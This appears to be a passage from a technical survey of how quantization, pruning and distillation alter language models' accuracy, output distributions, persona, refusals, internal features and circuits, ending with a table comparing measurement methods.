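One very large weight makes rounding much coarser. If the first weight were 7 instead of 0.70, the step would be 1 and the other three weights would all become 0. Widely used methods such as GPTQ and AWQ do more to limit the error than simple rounding does, so two 4-bit copies of one model made with different methods can differ in quality.

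### Accuracy and flips

Developers usually judge a compressed copy by its accuracy on standard tests. Suppose the original answers 700 of 1,000 questions correctly and the copy answers 690. Accuracy has fallen by only one percentage point, but the copy may have answered 60 questions wrong that the original got right, and 50 right that the original got wrong. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* (Dutta, Kwatra and colleagues, 2024) calls such changes flips, and in this example there are 110 of them, or 11% of the answers.

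Nikolić, Hadi Zadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Displacement Is Not Direction*, express the relationship as a formula. (This is not the Nikolić who tested model provenance with control models.) If $V$ answers flip out of $N$ and a share $f$ of the flips are gains, then

$$\text{accuracy of copy}=\text{accuracy of original}+\frac{V(2f-1)}{N}.$$

In the example, $V$ is 110 and $f$ is 50/110, so the last term is −10/1,000, or −1 percentage point. If exactly half the flips were gains, accuracy wouldn't change, however many answers flipped.

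Dutta and colleagues compared six quantization methods on seven tests, using the Llama 2 and Yi chat models. Accuracy stayed within 2% of the original models', but up to 13.6% of answers flipped from right to wrong or from wrong to right. Only GPTQ with 8-bit weights caused hardly any flips. These figures leave out wrong answers that changed to a different wrong answer. Counting these would have added 43% to the number of flips on MMLU.

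A copy damaged by compression gains almost as many right answers as it loses, because a model's wrong answers are less stable than its right ones. On MMLU, the 70-billion-weight Llama 2 model's first choice led its second by 0.76 in probability when the model was right, but by only 0.43 when it was wrong. One 4-bit method changed 5.0% of the right answers and 13.2% of the wrong ones. With four options, a changed wrong answer would have a one in three chance of becoming right if the other three were equally likely. The actual rate is somewhat higher because they aren't.

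Perplexity, another common test of compressed models, can hide changes in the same way. It measures how well a model predicts a text, and lower is better. It equals $e$ raised to the average negative log-probability the model gives the text's tokens. If the original gives two tokens probabilities of 0.4 and 0.4 and the copy gives them 0.2 and 0.8, both have a perplexity of 2.5, although their predictions are quite different.

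### Changed tokens and KL divergence

Counting flips requires questions with known answers, but a tester can compare output distributions on any text. The tester gives the original and the copy the same text and records both distributions at each of its $T$ positions. Top-token agreement is the share of positions where both models rank the same token first. With $p_t$ for the original's distribution at position $t$ and $q_t$ for the copy's, it is

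$$\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\mathbf 1\big[\arg\max p_t=\arg\max q_t\big],$$

where the bracket counts as 1 if the top tokens match and as 0 otherwise. The tester can also average the KL divergence or the total variation distance over the positions.

KL divergence and top-token agreement can rank the same changes differently. Suppose the original model gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33, and compression moves 0.06 from "all" to "the". The top token changes, but the KL divergence is 0.014 bits. If the original probabilities were 0.90 and 0.05, the same shift would leave the top token in place, but the KL divergence would be more than twice as large, at 0.033 bits.

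In *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models*, Felicio (2026) compared the share of changed top tokens with the average total variation distance. Felicio uses "flip" for a changed top token, not for a change between right and wrong answers. The study covered 802 altered copies of 19 open models with 1 billion to 72 billion weights. Most of the copies were quantized or pruned, and some had random noise added to their weights. The two measures were close, with a median ratio of 1.05, so a distance of 0.05 usually means that about 5% of the top tokens have changed.

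The KL divergence is harder to interpret because it grows with the square of a small disturbance. If compression shifts the logits twice as far, the gap between the top two tokens also changes by twice as much, but the divergence becomes about four times as large. The share of changed tokens therefore grows roughly with the square root of the divergence:

$$\text{share of changed top tokens}\approx\kappa\sqrt{D_{\mathrm{KL}}}.$$

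The factor $\kappa$ ranged from 0.13 to 0.57 across the models and texts when divergence is measured in nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). At a divergence of 0.04 nats, therefore, anywhere from 2.6% to 11% of the top tokens could have changed.

Most of this variation comes from averaging. Suppose a 100-token text has an average divergence of 0.01 nats. If the divergence is spread evenly, the top token could change at many positions, but if one position has a divergence of 1 nat and the rest have none, the top token can change only there. Felicio found that school mathematics texts resemble the second case, because the next token is nearly certain at most positions. Ordinary prose is closer to the first.

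A reported KL divergence is a good guide to how many tokens change only when the model and the text are the same. In that case, the copy with the smaller divergence had more changed tokens in just 0.2% of comparisons. When the models or texts differed, this happened in about 11% of comparisons, while total variation gave the wrong order in about 1%. Total variation also has limits, since in a later test with three new models, one had a median ratio of only 0.91 on computer code. Felicio didn't test distilled students, and fine-tuned models may also behave differently.

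Compression can change the wording of most answers even when it changes the model's most probable token at only a small share of positions. If it changes 2% of these tokens independently, a copy that always picks the most probable token has only a 13% chance of writing the same 100 tokens as the original. Real changes tend to cluster, which would raise that chance.

Copies made by simple rounding to 4 bits had a median divergence of 0.108 nats from their originals. At 2 bits, copies agreed with their originals on 0–6% of top tokens. The independently trained story models in Thakur and Khoury's benchmark agreed on about 78%, although children's stories are easy to predict. By this measure, a known copy can resemble its original less than an unrelated model would.

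#### Distance from the original and quality

These distances don't measure whether a copy has become better or worse. Felicio compressed Gemma 3 4B with magnitude pruning and with Wanda, and the two methods gave the same KL divergence and nearly the same share of changed tokens on a mathematics test. Magnitude pruning lowered accuracy by 33.3 percentage points, while Wanda raised it by 4.8 points.

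Nikolić and colleagues studied 28 quantized versions of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B and 41 of Devstral-Small-2-24B, a coding model. Across all versions, a higher KL divergence went with a lower average benchmark score (rank correlations of −0.72 and −0.86). Among the versions closest to the original, the correlations were 0.00 and −0.24, neither significant. The researchers chose the cut-off for this group so that no significant correlation would remain, which makes the result less striking.

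A separate test supports their conclusion. When only one of two quantized versions solved a coding problem, that version had the lower divergence from the original on that problem in only 42–49% of cases, depending on the pair. But within the group closest to the original, divergence correlated with the number of results that changed, at 0.94 for Qwen and 0.55 for Devstral. All four authors are affiliated with ByteShape, which publishes quantized models and so has an interest in how people rank them.

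KL divergence doesn't distinguish changes that improve an answer from changes that make it worse. This is a serious weakness for someone choosing a model to use, but not for someone measuring how much of the original's behaviour a copy retains, since an improved answer is also a departure from the original.

### Style, persona and refusals

A compressed copy of a model can differ from the original in many tokens and still write in the same style, because style depends on how often a model uses certain words and forms over many texts. TokenPrint gives a rough idea of how much compression preserves by comparing the 20 tokens that two models rank highest after each prompt. Wu and colleagues tested it on quantized copies of two models with 32 billion weights each.

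| Models compared | Overlap | Shared tokens out of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| One model, run in two numerical formats | 0.98 | 20 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and its 8-bit copy | 0.92 | 19 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B and its 4-bit copy | 0.85 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct and its 4-bit copy | 0.82 | 18 |
| Qwen2.5-32B base and Instruct versions | 0.81 | 18 |
| Models with no documented relationship (average) | 0.22 | 7 |

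All three copies are far closer to their originals than unrelated models usually are. The closest pair of different models in the collection, which share ancestry, scored 0.81. Rounding Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct to 4 bits therefore changed its likely next tokens about as much as instruction tuning had changed those of its base. A tester couldn't tell from a score of 0.82 whether one model was a quantized copy of the other or a fine-tuned descendant.

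TokenPrint doesn't directly measure tone or formatting. A more direct test would be to train a classifier, like the one Sun and colleagues used on chat models, to distinguish the original model's answers from those of its 4-bit copy.

#### A personality questionnaire

*When Personality Meets Quantization* (Fu, Li and colleagues, 2026) looked at persona instead. The researchers gave six Llama, Mistral and Qwen chat models the 60 statements of a Myers–Briggs questionnaire, which sorts people into 16 personality types. Each model rated on a seven-point scale how well each statement described it, and the researchers recorded the most probable rating. They repeated the test on two 4-bit copies and one 2-bit copy of each model.

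The 4-bit copies had the same type as their originals in 9 of 12 cases, and the 2-bit copies in 4 of 6. These matches are weak evidence that persona survives compression, because only two of the 16 types occurred. ENFJ, which the questionnaire associates with warmth and guidance, accounted for 19 of the 24 results. Fu and colleagues suggest that post-training gives many models this helpful character.

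When we compare each 4-bit copy with a reference set, the originals of the other five models, the types match in 33 of 60 cases, or 55%. A copy's type matches that of its own original 75% of the time, so a match is only weak evidence of origin, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.4. The questionnaire also records only how a model rates itself, and a model that rates itself as warm may not write warmly.

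#### Bias and refusals

An average can hide changes in how a model treats sensitive subjects, just as it hides flips. According to *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026), Hua and colleagues tested 50 quantized models on 13 measures of social bias and found that up to 21% of responses changed between biased and unbiased. Responses the model had been uncertain about were 3 to 11 times as likely to change as confident ones. Dutta and colleagues likewise found that answers with a small lead are the ones that flip.

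Refusing harmful requests is another stable habit of chat models. *Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) examines refusals in models that accept both images and text. NF4, a common 4-bit format, preserved refusals better than Wanda pruning, which removes weights. The NF4 copy refused coherently 33.9% of the time and gave incoherent output only 1.9% of the time. With Wanda, the results changed sharply somewhere between 30% and 50% of weights removed.

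Distinguishing coherent from incoherent output matters because researchers often detect refusals by searching for common phrases, as *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) notes. This method partly measures style, so it would count a damaged model's stock apology followed by nonsense as a refusal and miss a coherent refusal in unusual words.

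To detect compression, an observer should use a test more sensitive than a comparison of general style, such as model equality testing or FLIPS. Richardeau and colleagues tested whether FLIPS could distinguish model instances that included 4-bit and 8-bit versions of four models.

### Features after rounding and pruning

A compressed copy's internal representations may change even if its outputs hardly do. Researchers study these representations with sparse autoencoders, small additional networks that translate a model's activations into thousands of features. Many of these features correspond to something recognisable, such as a topic or a grammatical form, and only a few are active at a time.

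Duan took an autoencoder that other researchers had trained on Gemma 2 2B and applied it, unchanged, to quantized copies of the model. The original and each copy processed the same 500,000 tokens. For each feature, Duan calculated the correlation between its activity in the original and in each copy. Duan counted a feature as surviving if the correlation was above 0.9 and as damaged if it was below 0.5.

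| Version of Gemma 2 2B | Change in perplexity | Features that survived | In between | Damaged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 bits | +2.6% | 99.1% | 0.9% | 0% |
| 7 bits | −5.6% | 81.3% | 18.7% | 0% |
| 6 bits | +4.0% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 0% |
| 5 bits | +17.7% | 27.7% | 66.4% | 5.9% |
| 4 bits | +46.1% | 12.4% | 32.9% | 54.7% |
| 16% of weights pruned by magnitude | +6.1% | 38.6% | 61.2% | 0.2% |

At 7 bits, the copy predicted text slightly better than the original, although nearly a fifth of its features no longer met the standard for survival. When Duan tested longer passages, the 6-bit copy's perplexity was also 3.5% lower than the original's. The original's perplexity was unusually high in both tests (459 and 46), so these improvements may not appear in a better setup. Still, the 6-bit copy's perplexity was within 4% of the original's in both tests, although only half of its features survived.

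These percentages depend on the cut-off. In the much smaller Pythia-70M at 6 bits, 62% of features survived with a cut-off of 0.9, and 80% would have survived with a cut-off of 0.8. Most of the features that didn't survive were blurred rather than lost. Features with the strongest peak activity survived most often. In Gemma at 6 bits, 92% of features in the top quarter by peak activity survived, compared with 5% in the bottom quarter. Rounding adds a similar amount of noise everywhere, so it probably obscures weak signals first.

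Pruning and rounding damaged mostly the same features. When Duan ranked Gemma's features by how much each method damaged them, the two rankings had a correlation of 0.98. A feature's vulnerability therefore seems to depend more on the feature than on the compression method.

Duan used simple rounding, so the table may overstate the damage from methods such as GPTQ and AWQ. Duan also included no unrelated models for comparison. The results show how far each copy moved from the original, but not whether a 4-bit copy's features could still be distinguished from an unrelated model's.

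#### Familiar features in a broken model

In *How Pruning Reshapes Features*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied pruning in Gemma 3 1B, Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B. They trained a new autoencoder on each pruned copy instead of reusing one. They counted an original feature as surviving if it and a feature of the copy were each other's closest match and had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

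Wanda preserved more features than magnitude pruning did. With 30% of Gemma 2's weights removed, 79% of features survived Wanda and 21% survived magnitude pruning. With half of Llama's weights removed, 71% survived Wanda and 51% survived magnitude pruning.

When Borobia and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same model from different random starts, fewer than 4% of the features matched. The much higher match rates for pruned copies seem to depend on starting both autoencoders from the same random numbers. Someone who trained autoencoders from different starts on a model and its exact copy would find almost no shared features and might wrongly conclude that the models were unrelated.

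A pruned model can also keep more of its features and still make worse predictions. Removing 30% of Gemma 3's weights with Wanda preserved 67% of its features, compared with 52% for magnitude pruning. But Wanda raised perplexity from 64 to 822, while magnitude pruning raised it to 333.

The contrast is even greater with half the weights removed. An autoencoder trained on the original Gemma 3 left 1.1% of the variation in the original's activations unexplained, and only 2.4% in the copy pruned with Wanda. Yet the pruned copy had a perplexity of 34,020, which means it could no longer predict text. Directions with large variation may dominate this measure of unexplained variation, as they can dominate CKA.

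Borobia and colleagues also switched off individual features to see how much each one affected the original model's outputs. On average, the features that survived pruning affected the outputs no more than the features that were lost. Counting surviving features therefore measures how closely the copy resembles the original internally, and testers have to check separately whether the copy still uses those features in the same way.

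### How distilled students differ inside

Training a student only on its teacher's outputs does not specifically push it to adopt the teacher's internal methods, and it may not even match the outputs. In 2021, Stanton and colleagues found that students can struggle to reproduce their teachers' distributions even when they are large enough to do so, because the training problem is hard to solve. Haskins and Adams cite this result in *Distilled Circuits* (2025) and suggest that distillation often guides a student's training without producing an exact imitation. In a later example, Thakur and Khoury's students matched their teachers' top tokens only slightly more often than independent models did.

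Haskins and Adams examined what happens inside. Their main teacher was GPT-2, with 12 layers and 124 million weights, and the student was DistilGPT2, with 6 layers and 82 million. Both had to continue a sequence of numbers scattered among other words, as in "Van done in 1. Hat done in 2". The researchers looked for each model's circuit for this task in three steps:

1. Measure how much higher the model's logit is for the correct next number than for the last number already in the sequence.
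2. Replace the output of one component with its average on scrambled sequences, and measure again. A component here is either an attention head, which moves information between tokens, or a block of ordinary units.
3. Keep the component in the circuit if the difference falls by at least 20%.

The circuits accounted for most of the behaviour. When the researchers disabled everything outside the circuit, the logit difference fell by about 19% in the teacher and 20% in the student. When they disabled only the circuit, the teacher's difference dropped from 6.12 to −0.28 and the student's fell from 3.75 to −0.31, so the wrong number had a slightly higher logit than the right one in both models.

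The student's circuit differed from the teacher's in structure as well as size. One attention head in GPT-2 attended to earlier items in the sequence, and the researchers found no such head in the student. Elsewhere, the student combined several of the teacher's functions in a single component. It therefore relied more on fewer components, which could make it less robust if one fails. Haskins and Adams saw similar changes in DistilBERT and in Minitron, a distilled version of Llama 3.1 8B, although the details differed.

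At least one of these students, Minitron, began as a pruned copy of its teacher, so the group doesn't isolate the effect of distillation into fresh weights. Minitron shows that a model descended from another can reorganise how it performs a task, so a difference between two models' circuits is weak evidence that they are unrelated.

Developers can also deliberately make a student's circuits more like its teacher's. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) trained students to match selected parts of the teacher's circuits as well as its outputs. These students learned to perform tasks with mechanisms aligned with the teacher's and did better than students trained on outputs alone. Mechanisms, like style, can therefore pass from one model to another through training, without anyone copying the weights.

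### Choosing a measure

Accuracy, flips and the output distances apply to every kind of compression, but each kind also raises its own questions. The table lists the most useful measures for each kind. The distillation rows cover students that start from fresh weights.

| Compression | Method | Access needed | What it detects | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quantization | Accuracy change | Answers to questions with known solutions | Overall loss of ability | Gains and losses that cancel out |
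| Quantization | Flips | The same, for both original and copy | Individual answers that became right or wrong | Changes from one wrong answer to another, and changes in wording |
| Quantization | Top-token agreement or total variation | Token probabilities from both models on the same text | How often the preferred token changes | Whether the changes are improvements, and how they build up over a long answer |
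| Quantization | KL divergence | The same | Any shift in probabilities, even if the top token stays the same | How many tokens changed, when the models or texts differ |
| Quantization | Model equality testing or FLIPS | Text from the service and from reference copies | That a service's outputs differ from the reference, or which known configuration it runs | The cause of a difference, or a configuration that is not on the list |
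| Pruning | Features read by the original's autoencoder | Activations of both models | Features that weakened or disappeared | Whether the copy still works |
| Pruning | Centred weight signature | Both sets of weights, with the same width and number of layers | Shared ancestry, even after heavy pruning | Loss of behaviour, and ancestry when pruning removed whole layers or units |
| Distillation | KL divergence from the teacher | Token probabilities from both models, with the same tokenizer | How closely the student imitates the teacher's outputs | Whether the models share weights or mechanisms |
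| Distillation | Comparison of circuits | Weights and activations of both models | Functions that the student dropped, merged or kept | Ancestry, and behaviour on other tasks |
| Distillation | Centred weight signature | Both sets of weights, with the same width and number of layers | That the student inherited no weights | That the student learned from the teacher |
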